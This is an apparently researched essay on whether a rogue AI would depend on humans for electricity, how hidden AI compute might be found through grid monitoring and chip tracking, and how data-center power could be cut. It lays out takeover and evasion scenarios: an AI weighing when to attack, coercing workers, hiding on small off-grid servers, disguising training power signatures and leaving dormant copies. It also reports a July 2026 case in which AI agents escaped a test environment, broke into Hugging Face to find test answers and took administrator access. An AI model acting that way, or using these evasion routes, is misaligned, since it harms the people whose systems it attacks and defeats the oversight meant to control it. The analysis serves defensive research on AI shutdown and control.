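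It is harder to judge whether such an AI could ever run a chip factory. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will probably have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that more capable systems may learn an unfamiliar task quickly by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first.

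Heninger accepts that an AI might work everything out. But he argues that it could not be confident of doing so without trying, and that an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still cannot do an electrician's job without training.

How strongly this should deter an AI depends on what would happen if it waited. Suppose its chance of surviving is *p* if it attacks now and *q* if it first learns to do without people, and that people have a chance *d* of stopping it while it prepares. If it cares only about survival, it does better to attack now only when

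*p* > *q* × (1 − *d*).

If *p* is 30% and *q* is 95%, *d* has to be above about 68%. An AI that expected to stay hidden would wait, but one that expected people to find it soon might attack despite the poor odds. Searching for rogue AIs could therefore weaken the deterrent for those not yet found.

A commenter on Heninger's post at AI Impacts agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, and finds it interesting to ask how long. But the commenter thinks that Heninger does not try to "think from the AI's perspective", as someone who had these problems and wanted to solve them would, and that he therefore misses obvious partial solutions and overstates the difficulties.

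This criticism seems fair. Heninger mostly asks whether an AI could replace the whole supply chain, when it might only need to keep a small part running long enough to build something better. Choosing a durable power source, collecting spares and using existing chips would all give it more time. But the criticism doesn't undermine Heninger's main argument, which is about an AI that attacks without any of these preparations.

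### Would people notice it practicing?

The safest course for an AI would be to test every skill before it acted, but Heninger argues that people would notice. It may be very hard to tell whether an intelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it should be much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid, because physical work takes up space, uses materials and needs suppliers.

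This is Heninger's best reply, and it works well against an AI that has to practice in secret. But if companies pay AI systems to run power plants and factories, the systems will practice openly, and people will see it as ordinary business. In January 2026, Cotra expected AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI could do it, because they could then expand faster and more cheaply.

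Cotra was describing a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just staying switched on would take many robots to maintain power equipment and buildings. Growth would also require mines, chip factories and new power plants. An AI might be able to stay on years before it could grow, and staying on would be enough to get it through the period in which Heninger expects it to die.

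The definition depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be capable of running a power plant through robots, but if people still did the maintenance, it would not have the robots to do the work. Cotra expects the gap between AI being capable of such work and companies deploying it to last no more than a couple of years within the AI industry.

In a later issue of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that the economy is still far from running without people. If people stopped working in any major sector, its output would fall to zero, because even the best tractors do not farm by themselves. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything in a sector without human help. She thinks AI research is close to that point and that AI production, which includes chips and power plants, is further away.

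Nobody knows how much of the economy an AI would have to take over. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, doubted that one could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, since chip factories and power plants rely on thousands of other industries. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that the necessary part must be smaller than the whole economy, because an economy without pianos or piano teachers could still reproduce itself. That is true, but it leaves open how much smaller. A society of machines would not need farms or hospitals, but it would still need steel, lubricants, bearings and trucks.

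Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how soon AI could become self-sufficient, and much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

### What robots can do so far

In July 2026, Google DeepMind reported results for Gemini Robotics 2, a model that controls several kinds of robot. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running the model picked up objects from a table in 68% of attempts and from the floor in 46%. It succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. Repair work consists largely of tasks like screwing in a bulb, where a part has to go into exactly the right place.

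The model did better with simple grippers than with fingered hands, though the gripper tasks were also easier. Humanoid Guide reports that on a robot with grippers, the model succeeded in 74% of general pick-and-place attempts. With fingered hands, it tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and completed a task with a dustpan in 32%. Google DeepMind says dexterous work with several fingers remains challenging.

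All of these are short tasks with household objects. Grid repair is much less predictable. A crew may have to find a broken line after a storm, clear a fallen tree, climb a pole, and fit a part that does not quite match the old one, while working close to equipment that can kill a person or destroy a robot. Replacing a large transformer requires cranes, special vehicles and a usable route to the site, and if there is no spare, someone has to build one.

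Long jobs are also harder than short ones. If a repair had 50 steps and a robot succeeded at each with 96% probability, it would complete the whole job only 13% of the time. If it could recognize every failed step and retry it once, its success rate would rise to about 92%. Robots are getting better at checking their work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that can verify success, suggest corrections, and let different kinds of robot hand work to one another. But a robot can only retry a step if the first attempt did no damage, and a mistake on a high-voltage line may destroy the equipment or the robot.

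There are also few humanoid robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 16,000 in 2025, and that most of today's models cannot do much useful work. Production has been doubling every six months. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which would currently allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Many humanoid bodies come from China, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes. A ban might slow the spread of humanoids in the US, but it would not stop factories elsewhere from making them.

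The robots themselves would need maintenance. Lee compares the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A fleet of such robots would need its own supply of motors, batteries and gears, and other robots to fit them. Cotra thinks the robots' control software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies. The results for Gemini Robotics 2 do not settle whether Cotra is right, and they provide little evidence about durability, Lee's main concern.

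### Keeping people at work

An AI could avoid most of these problems by keeping some workers alive and persuading or forcing them to maintain its equipment. One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects this to be the cheapest and fastest way for an AI that wanted to expand to become self-sufficient, though it might rely on the workers for several human generations. Heninger replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold many different beliefs. That seems much harder than winning over a small group it chose itself.

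How hard it would be for an AI to coerce the people it needs depends on how many it needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are currently necessary to sustain the world's AI systems, but nobody has made a careful count. An AI could hardly coerce that many without first controlling governments. If automation reduced the number to a few thousand, captives or willing helpers might be enough. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track the number over time, because it would be a more useful warning sign than most measures of AI capability.

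The workers would not have to be experts. Cotra and Lee both discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes people would refuse. He also doubts a few thousand people would be enough. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there to do the work that its machines cannot. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labor will come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires better AI but not better robots.

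### An AI that does not need to survive

Heninger argues that an AI with long-term goals would want to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care about its survival, but it would also have less reason to gather power or kill everyone.

This covers most cases, but not goals that would be complete once people were gone. An AI whose only objective was to minimize future human emissions of carbon dioxide could achieve it by killing everyone, and it would lose nothing by shutting down a day later. Heninger notes that some people commit murder-suicide, and treats an AI equivalent as a real but smaller problem.

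An AI might also want to survive but fail to plan far enough ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The system plays the part of an evil AI, does enormous damage, and later finds that it needs maintenance and nobody is left to provide it. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Such an AI would need less ability than one that could remove people and survive, so the danger might arrive sooner. It would eventually lose power because the grid relies on people, but only after the harm was done.

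### Which plans the dependence affects

An AI that wants to survive and understands that it depends on people for power would not suddenly attack humanity before it has a power source it can maintain. This protection is valuable because the AI might otherwise have reason to attack early. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even an AI indifferent to people would remove them to use their resources and to stop them from building a rival. One commenter replies that these resources would be trivial to a very powerful AI, and that a weak AI has a stronger motive because killing most people might be its easiest way to win a conflict. But a weak AI is also the most likely to need those people to keep its power on.

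If an AI planned to replace people before removing them, its dependence on them would only delay the plan, perhaps by a few years if Cotra is right and by decades if Lee is. Delay gives people time to detect the AI or correct its goals, but it does not automatically favor them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI would have no reason to hurry once people had lost control for good. The AI's dependence on people could also shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes this process for machines in space, which would at first rely on Earth for precision components and spare parts and later make more of their own. On the ground, an AI might start by operating power plants, then take over routine repairs, and only much later make its own transformers and chips.

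Needing people to run the grid would not hinder an AI whose plan leaves them at work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. People could also lose influence without a seizure of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this could happen gradually, without any acute disaster, as people delegate more and more decisions to AI. In all of these cases, the AI would have good reason to protect the grid and pay the people who run it, and most of those workers could keep supplying it with power without knowing that anything was wrong.

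## How much electricity a rogue AI needs, and whether it can be found

Workers who were unknowingly supplying a rogue AI with power could cut it off only if somebody told them where it was running. How hard the AI is to locate depends mostly on what it is doing. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires a site visible to utilities and in satellite images, but running a copy of a finished model may take only one server, which draws about as much power as 15 or 20 homes.

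### Training takes a large site, or many small ones

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates what a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. That is roughly 25 times what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. If NVIDIA H100 chips with a peak rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second worked at 40% of that rate for 740 days, the run would need

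10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.39 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 19,800 chips.

With cooling, the chips would draw about 32 MW around the clock, as much as 26,000 homes use. Two years is also slow for an AI developer. Finishing in 90 days would take about eight times as many chips and 260 MW.

Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The utility would know about a 32 MW customer earlier, because it would have to arrange the connection. Hiding the load inside another business would also be difficult. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden computers, and only around fifty US industrial sites are large enough.

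A developer could instead split the training among many small sites that exchange their results from time to time. Parshall's smallest site has 16 H100 chips and draws about 26 kW with cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 130 of these sites two years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that power use would be a poor way to find scattered sites, since even 5,000 H100s draw only about 6 MW.

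Random inspections could still work, because a run with many sites gives inspectors many chances. If *S* sites are hidden among *N* possible hosts, the number of visits needed to find at least one with probability *g* is about

*N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*)].

Parshall estimates that 235,000 US sites could hide a 16-chip installation. If 131 of them did, inspectors would need about 5,300 visits over two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes around 30,000 visits a year. The estimate assumes that inspectors always recognize the computers when they visit the right site. If they recognized them only half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

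Training also becomes easier to hide as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32 MW to train now would take about 11 MW a year later, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. Frontier training runs may stay large, though, because developers keep spending more.

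### Running a copy takes a few servers

A convenient figure for an AI server is 10 kW, close to the 10.2 kW rating of NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server. The newer B300 server draws 14.5 kW but does much more work. The last column of the table adds 30% for cooling and electrical losses, which is usual for large sites.

| Servers | At 10 kW each | At 14.5 kW each | At 14.5 kW, with cooling and losses |
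|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kW | 14.5 kW | 19 kW |
| 100 | 1 MW | 1.45 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 10,000 | 100 MW | 145 MW | 190 MW |

Some newer models are probably much larger than Llama 3 405B, which fits on one B300 server, but they would still need only a few servers. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on three, which together draw less than 60 kW with cooling.

A single server could run on solar power without the grid. If solar panels average 20% of their maximum output, counting nights and clouds (a capacity factor of 20%), a 10 kW server needs 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 kW of panels, which would cover slightly less than a tennis court. It also needs 150 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of storage to run through 15 dark hours. A B300 server with cooling needs about 95 kW of panels and 285 kWh of storage.

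These are averages, so the server would have to shut down in long cloudy spells unless it had more panels and batteries. Shutdowns would delay the AI but not harm it, since the model would still be on the server's disk. A utility would have no meter at such a site, and Parshall's estimates exclude off-grid power. However, a person would have to buy, install and maintain the equipment, because robots cannot yet do this alone.

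An AI with only a few servers would be hard to find, but it would get less done. If it wanted 10,000 servers in one place, it would need one of the world's larger data centers, and people already know where those are.

Finding one copy of a rogue AI would leave the others running, whereas a single discovery can expose a secret training project and the people behind it. If there were 100 copies and people had an independent 99% chance of finding each, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all. Even if there were only one copy, at one of Parshall's 235,000 sites, inspectors choosing sites at random would have to visit about 223,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

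### What meters and records can reveal

Most US commercial billing meters now record energy use every hour or every 15 minutes, and utilities already use such data to find unusual loads. Parshall describes how Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, in a search for cannabis growers. A site with 16 H100 chips would draw about seven times that much.

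Some growers in British Columbia stole power by bypassing their meters. BC Hydro, the utility there, compared the energy that entered each part of its network with the energy it billed for, and looked for thieves where the two did not match. It eventually reduced theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower was using 20 to 40 kW, so the same method should find one or two servers running on stolen power.

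Commercial buildings provide more cover. About 943,000 in the United States draw more than 25 kW on average, so a small group of servers would not stand out by size. Its steady load might stand out, since most businesses use much less power at night. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, fewer than 1% had a load as constant as that of AI servers. But looking for a steady load is of little use if the servers share a meter with a much larger customer. Searching local feeder lines for sudden changes in load would produce false alarms, and one a day on each of the roughly 200,000 lines in the US would add up to six million a month.

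These methods look for servers where nobody expects them. But a rogue AI might well be in an ordinary data center, where the utility expects a large and steady load. The utility bills the owner of the building, who may have hundreds of customers, and the bill does not show what any of them is running.

Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, have more useful records. These usually show which account used which machine, when, and who paid. Investigators who know which account to look for could use them to find the AI quickly. But if the account was stolen, the records may point to its rightful owner. Providers also don't routinely inspect their customers' programs, so an AI that paid its bills and attracted no complaints might look like any other customer.

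Scher and Thiergart prefer to track AI chips from the factory, because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are far more than a rogue AI would need. If the AI rented its servers, investigators might know who owned the chips but not that a rogue AI was using them.

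### Why power data cannot identify a model

Faster meters can show what kind of computing a site is doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect the rhythm of AI training. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A meter that reports every 15 minutes would average about 900 cycles into one number, hiding the rhythm. An operator can also disguise the rhythm, but the paper's best disguise nearly doubled the computing needed in small-scale tests,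 and in some cases more than tripled it. With a full day of readings, the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. All the power data was simulated, so the method may do worse at a real data center.

Power measurements taken closer to the chip reveal more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This method requires physical access to the chip, so it helps inspectors only at sites they have already found.

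Neither method shows which model is running. A rogue copy of a model does the same kind of arithmetic as an obedient one on the same chips, so their power use should be similar. At best, the data would show that a site is doing inference, which many data centers do all day. Power monitoring is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on training than to finding a rogue AI. It could also help after a shutdown, because a meter outside the AI's control can show whether a site is off.

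### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

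Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were reportedly involved in unauthorized communication between July 7 and 13 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 700 reportedly took part in the attack itself (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

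The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, parts of which were in a public cloud. They also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and used accounts on four other services, but stopping the model at OpenAI was enough to stop them everywhere. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's reports, except the attack dates, which come from Fortune (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 9–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
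| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, blocked the test and restricted network access |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of models and locked the model files |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it |
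| July 29 | OpenAI shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found later |

Hugging Face and OpenAI did not need power data to stop the attack or find its source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had already stopped the activity on its own servers but did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection when it found login credentials that its agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation.

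Power use would probably have looked normal. If one server could run 50 agents at a time, which is only a guess, 1,200 agents would have needed 24 servers and about 450 kW, including cooling. That is less than 0.05% of the load on a gigawatt campus. The tests were also legitimate work, so the same servers would have been running even if no agent had misbehaved.

Before July 19, the people who could have ordered a power cut did not know they had a reason to. After that, software commands worked, and cutting the power would have interrupted other research and erased any evidence that was only in the machines' working memory. A power cut might still have been a useful fallback, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If the agents had used that access to lock out the staff, somebody could have switched off the cluster by hand from inside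 the building, without calling the utility.

The delay in recognizing the problem mattered much more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams saw some of the unusual behavior in late May, and that early signs should have led to a faster response. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, members of Congress proposed a law requiring shutdown tools, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

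The last entry in the table casts the most doubt on the power-cut claim. OpenAI was searching its own systems with full access to its records, and still took ten days after the alert to find and stop that version. A search across several unrelated companies would probably take longer.

### Where a power cut fits best

A power cut is most useful when software commands have failed, the whole AI is in one place, and few people depend on the same power supply. The three cases below are ordered from the best fit to the worst.

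| Where the AI runs | Can people find it? | What else would lose power? | How well a power cut fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known site | Yes | Other work at the site | Well, if no copies have left |
| Rented servers at several firms | Perhaps, from account and network records | Thousands of unrelated customers | Poorly, except as a fallback for particular racks |
| Scattered personal devices | Rarely all of them | Homes and businesses | Very poorly |

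Koopmanschap and Barten note that at a single known facility, the operator can cut power to every chip from one point. A site with its own gas plant would have to shut that down too. Cutting the power could work even if the AI had taken over the site's software, but only if the model's files had never left the building. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the files of powerful models at a few very secure sites, which they suggest may be the only chance to monitor every running copy.

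Rented servers are a much worse target for a power cut. Suppose a rogue AI has ten servers in each of five data centers, and each data center draws 100 MW. The ten servers would draw about 0.19 MW, so more than 99.8% of the load lost by cutting power to each site would belong to others. A cloud provider that knew which account to block could stop those ten machines and leave the rest running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Companies are therefore building tools that stop individual agents and cancel their credentials. If an AI had disabled these tools, staff could still disconnect its racks.

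A rogue AI running on personal computers would be the hardest to detect or shut off through the grid, but at present these machines limit what it can do. Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so it would need 34 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models can run on one laptop, which draws less power than many household appliances and can run for hours on its battery. Utilities would have to black out whole neighborhoods to cut the power to thousands of these machines.

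Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that the technology for controlling AI is ready to use at data centers but not on consumer computers. They also warn that preventing people from using a powerful model is very hard once its files are public.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes isolating a hostile AI first, then shutting down networks and computing, and turning to power infrastructure only in the most extreme cases. Even if the power were cut, the AI might have left dormant copies on scattered devices. A dormant copy is a file on a disk, so it would not show up on an electricity meter and would still be there when the power came back.

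## What happens inside a data center when its grid supply is cut

A utility can disconnect a single known site from the grid in a fraction of a second by opening a breaker. At most data centers, the chips would keep running on backup power. The backup equipment responds only to voltage, so it would start after a deliberate cut as it would after an accidental outage. To stop the chips, people must also disconnect the backup supply, which usually requires somebody inside the site.

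### From the open breaker to the empty tank

*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (Zheng, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 100 MW site in enough detail to show the first fractions of a second after the voltage drops. In the simulated design, the servers normally take power straight from the grid while the UPS keeps its batteries charged. If the voltage stays below 70% of normal for 20 milliseconds, a switch isolates the UPS from the grid and the batteries take over the servers. The servers keep working through this short gap on energy stored in their power supplies. The batteries also run the fans that move air through the server room, but the chillers and cooling towers that get rid of the heat have no battery supply in this design, so their motors stop.

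Generators start next, a few seconds after the interruption, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). They are usually diesel because diesel engines respond quickly.

| Time after the utility breaker opens | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Grid voltage disappears, and the chillers and cooling towers stop |
| 20 milliseconds | Batteries take over the servers and fans |
| A few seconds | Diesel generators start |
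| 10 seconds to a minute | Generators take over the load, and the chillers restart |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Batteries would run out if no generator had started |
| 1 to 2 days | Fuel tanks run empty, unless trucks refill them |

The last three rows give common design values for data centers in general, because operators publish little about backup power at particular AI sites.

The generators usually have to power the whole facility. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), which compares ways of powering AI sites, the diesel system must meet the facility's full demand even if the site also has its own gas plant. The fuel stored on site then limits how long the generators can run.

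A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters for each kilowatt-hour it produces. A site drawing 100 MW, or 100,000 kW, would therefore use

100,000 × 0.27 = 27,000 liters an hour,

which is roughly one road tanker. In 48 hours it would use about 1.3 million liters. A gigawatt campus would need ten times as much, and storing that much diesel is expensive, so some of the largest sites may have less than two days' supply.

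A rogue AI that had taken over the site's software could make the fuel last much longer by pausing all other work and running only the servers it needed. At 10 MW, the same 1.3 million liters would last 20 days, provided the generators could share fuel and the idle ones were switched off. Even two days would be more than enough time for the AI to copy itself to another site if it can do so in minutes.

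Backup power has already kept data centers running at scale after they lost their grid connection, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent examples. In July 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia moved about 1.5 GW of load to their own backup systems after a line fault, according to Mughees and colleagues.

AI work may wear this equipment out faster than ordinary computing does. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power draw have forced some operators to replace batteries within months or even weeks. Cranks have broken off small gas engines, and turbines at xAI's site in Memphis developed cracks. One person involved in financing AI data centers told Malik that some of these centers run only about 80% of the time. So the backup might fail during a power cut, but nobody could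 count on that.

### Sites with less backup

Some AI sites leave out part of the backup to save money. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the AI chips at the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta have no on-site generation, no UPS and no second power feed to each machine. The site is large. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that it has about 321 MW of computing equipment.

A common argument for building less backup is that training can pause and resume from a saved copy. Microsoft instead argues that Atlanta's grid supply is reliable enough. The company expects the site to have power 99.99% of the time (about 53 minutes without power a year) at the cost of a site that has it 99.9% of the time (nearly nine hours without power a year).

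Uptime Institute's *AI Training Resiliency* (2025) predicts that AI chips will be too expensive for operators to keep spare machines ready for a training run. A company that needs its results quickly might therefore spend more on making the whole building reliable.

A site like Fairwater Atlanta is the easiest kind to shut down from outside. Its AI chips have no batteries between them and the grid, so they would lose power almost as soon as the utility opened its breaker. Microsoft's description covers only the AI chips, however, so storage and network equipment may still have backup power.

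### Supplies that a grid operator does not control

A data center with its own power plant can run without the grid for years, rather than the few days that diesel generators allow. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility would have taken many years to connect it, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks these projects through permits and satellite images. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas, describes a 366 MW plant that will power Meta's data center in El Paso with 813 small gas generators. The plant will have no grid connection for its first five years, so a utility could not cut the data center's power by opening a breaker.

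A gas plant depends on a pipeline, and the pipeline's operator could close a valve. Few sites can store much natural gas, so the turbines would soon stop, but the diesel generators would then start. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that this happened by accident in July 2026, when an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel.

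Some sites will use fuel cells, which turn gas or hydrogen into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle and OpenAI plan 2.45 GW of them at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, although the state has blocked the pipeline that would supply the gas. Hydrogen can also serve as backup. In 2023, Microsoft ran a data center for 48 hours on a 1.5 MW hydrogen system, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026).

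Large batteries usually hold only a few hours of supply, but they last longer when the load is smaller. The same paper describes a 50 MW battery that Meta is installing beside a solar plant in New Mexico to support its data center during grid disruptions. The battery can run at full power for four hours, so it stores 200 MWh and could carry half the load of a 100 MW site for that time. One server with its cooling draws about 19 kW, and the same battery could in principle supply it for more than a year, ignoring losses.

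A data center's dedicated power plant may belong to a separate company. Williams, a pipeline company, is building two 200 MW gas plants for Meta's campuses in Ohio. Anyone who wanted to cut off such a site would have to reach staff at both the power plant and the data center.

Several companies, including Google and SpaceX, also plan to put AI chips on satellites powered by solar panels. Nobody could open a breaker there by hand, so operators would have to send a shutdown command by radio. That would work only if the satellite's control system still carried out commands. Otherwise, operators could refuse to relay the satellite's data, which would isolate the AI but leave it running. A safer design would turn the chips off automatically whenever a coded signal from the ground stopped arriving.

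Most AI data centers still rely on the grid. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, with a combined capacity of over 115 GW. Only 4.9 GW of this was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction, according to *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026). Cleanview had counted about 2 GW operating in mid-2026. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, a smaller rise than these figures imply, so some of the apparent increase probably comes from a change in how Cleanview counts.

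Forecasts for new sites range from about a quarter to more than half:

- S&P Global projects that on-site generation will meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030.
- Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, gives a figure of 22.5 GW from the energy data firm Enverus, or about 36% of the data center capacity that the United States will add between 2026 and 2030.
- Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

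The last of these assumes much more construction, with annual additions growing from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. Enverus' figure seems the most useful of the three because it covers a defined period and falls within the IEA's range of 15 to 27 GW for 2030.

Many of these plants are meant to be temporary. On-site power costs at least twice what large customers usually pay for grid electricity, and S&P Global expects most sites to connect to the grid eventually. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that it may be profitable to keep the gas plants running after that. A site that kept its plant would be harder to cut off than one that never joined the grid, because it would have a grid connection as well as a gas plant, diesel generators and batteries.

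### Where people could remove the power

All of these supplies must pass through the site's own wiring to reach the chips, so cutting the power closer to the chips leaves fewer alternative supplies. The table compares five places to cut it at a site with ordinary backup.

| Where | Time until the chips stop | What loses its supply | Who has to act | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility feeder | Hours or days | The whole site, but only from the grid | The utility or grid operator | Everything with backup power |
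| Site switchgear | Minutes, when the batteries run out | A building or part of one | The site's electrical staff | Work in other buildings |
| Emergency power-off | Less than a second | A server room | Anyone who can reach the button | Other rooms, and files on disks |
| Rack | Less than a second per rack | One rack | A technician | The neighboring racks |
| Chip | Less than a second | One chip or server | Staff with working control software | The rest of the rack |

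The feeder is the line that brings power from the utility's substation. At a data center, grid and generator power meet at the switchgear, a set of cabinets containing circuit breakers. Opening the breakers after that junction cuts off both supplies at once, leaving only the batteries.

An emergency power-off button is the fastest way to cut power to a whole room by hand. It exists mainly to protect firefighters and staff from live equipment, and a properly wired one disconnects the batteries too. Some data centers don't have one, because an accidental press would shut down every server in the room.

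Disconnecting individual racks is precise but slow. A gigawatt campus might hold about 3,850 racks of 200 kW each. At one minute per rack, one technician would take 64 hours to switch them all off, and 20 would take just over three hours. This method could work well against a rogue AI on ten known servers, but not against one that might be anywhere on the campus.

Switching off individual chips by command would let all other work continue, but a rogue AI might have disabled or taken over the software that sends the command. Companies could instead build the controls into the chips. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of such hardware as low, meaning that it lacks working prototypes or a settled design. They do consider some data-center controls ready, including kill switches for chips.

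People can also unplug selected machines by hand. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming the shutdown with cameras or inspections, since a chip stacked on a table cannot be running. They also recommend keeping AI chips out of buildings that house other important computers, so switching off a whole building would do less harm.

Colgan and colleagues rank six responses to an out-of-control AI and put disconnection from the grid last, because it is the least precise and most costly. They rank a shutdown by the data center's operator fourth. That can fail if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. Disconnection from the grid doesn't need the operator's consent, but it leaves the backup power running, and an unwilling operator could keep ordering diesel. So if the operator refuses, outsiders would probably have to enter the site or stop its fuel deliveries.

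### What a sudden loss does to chips, cooling and data

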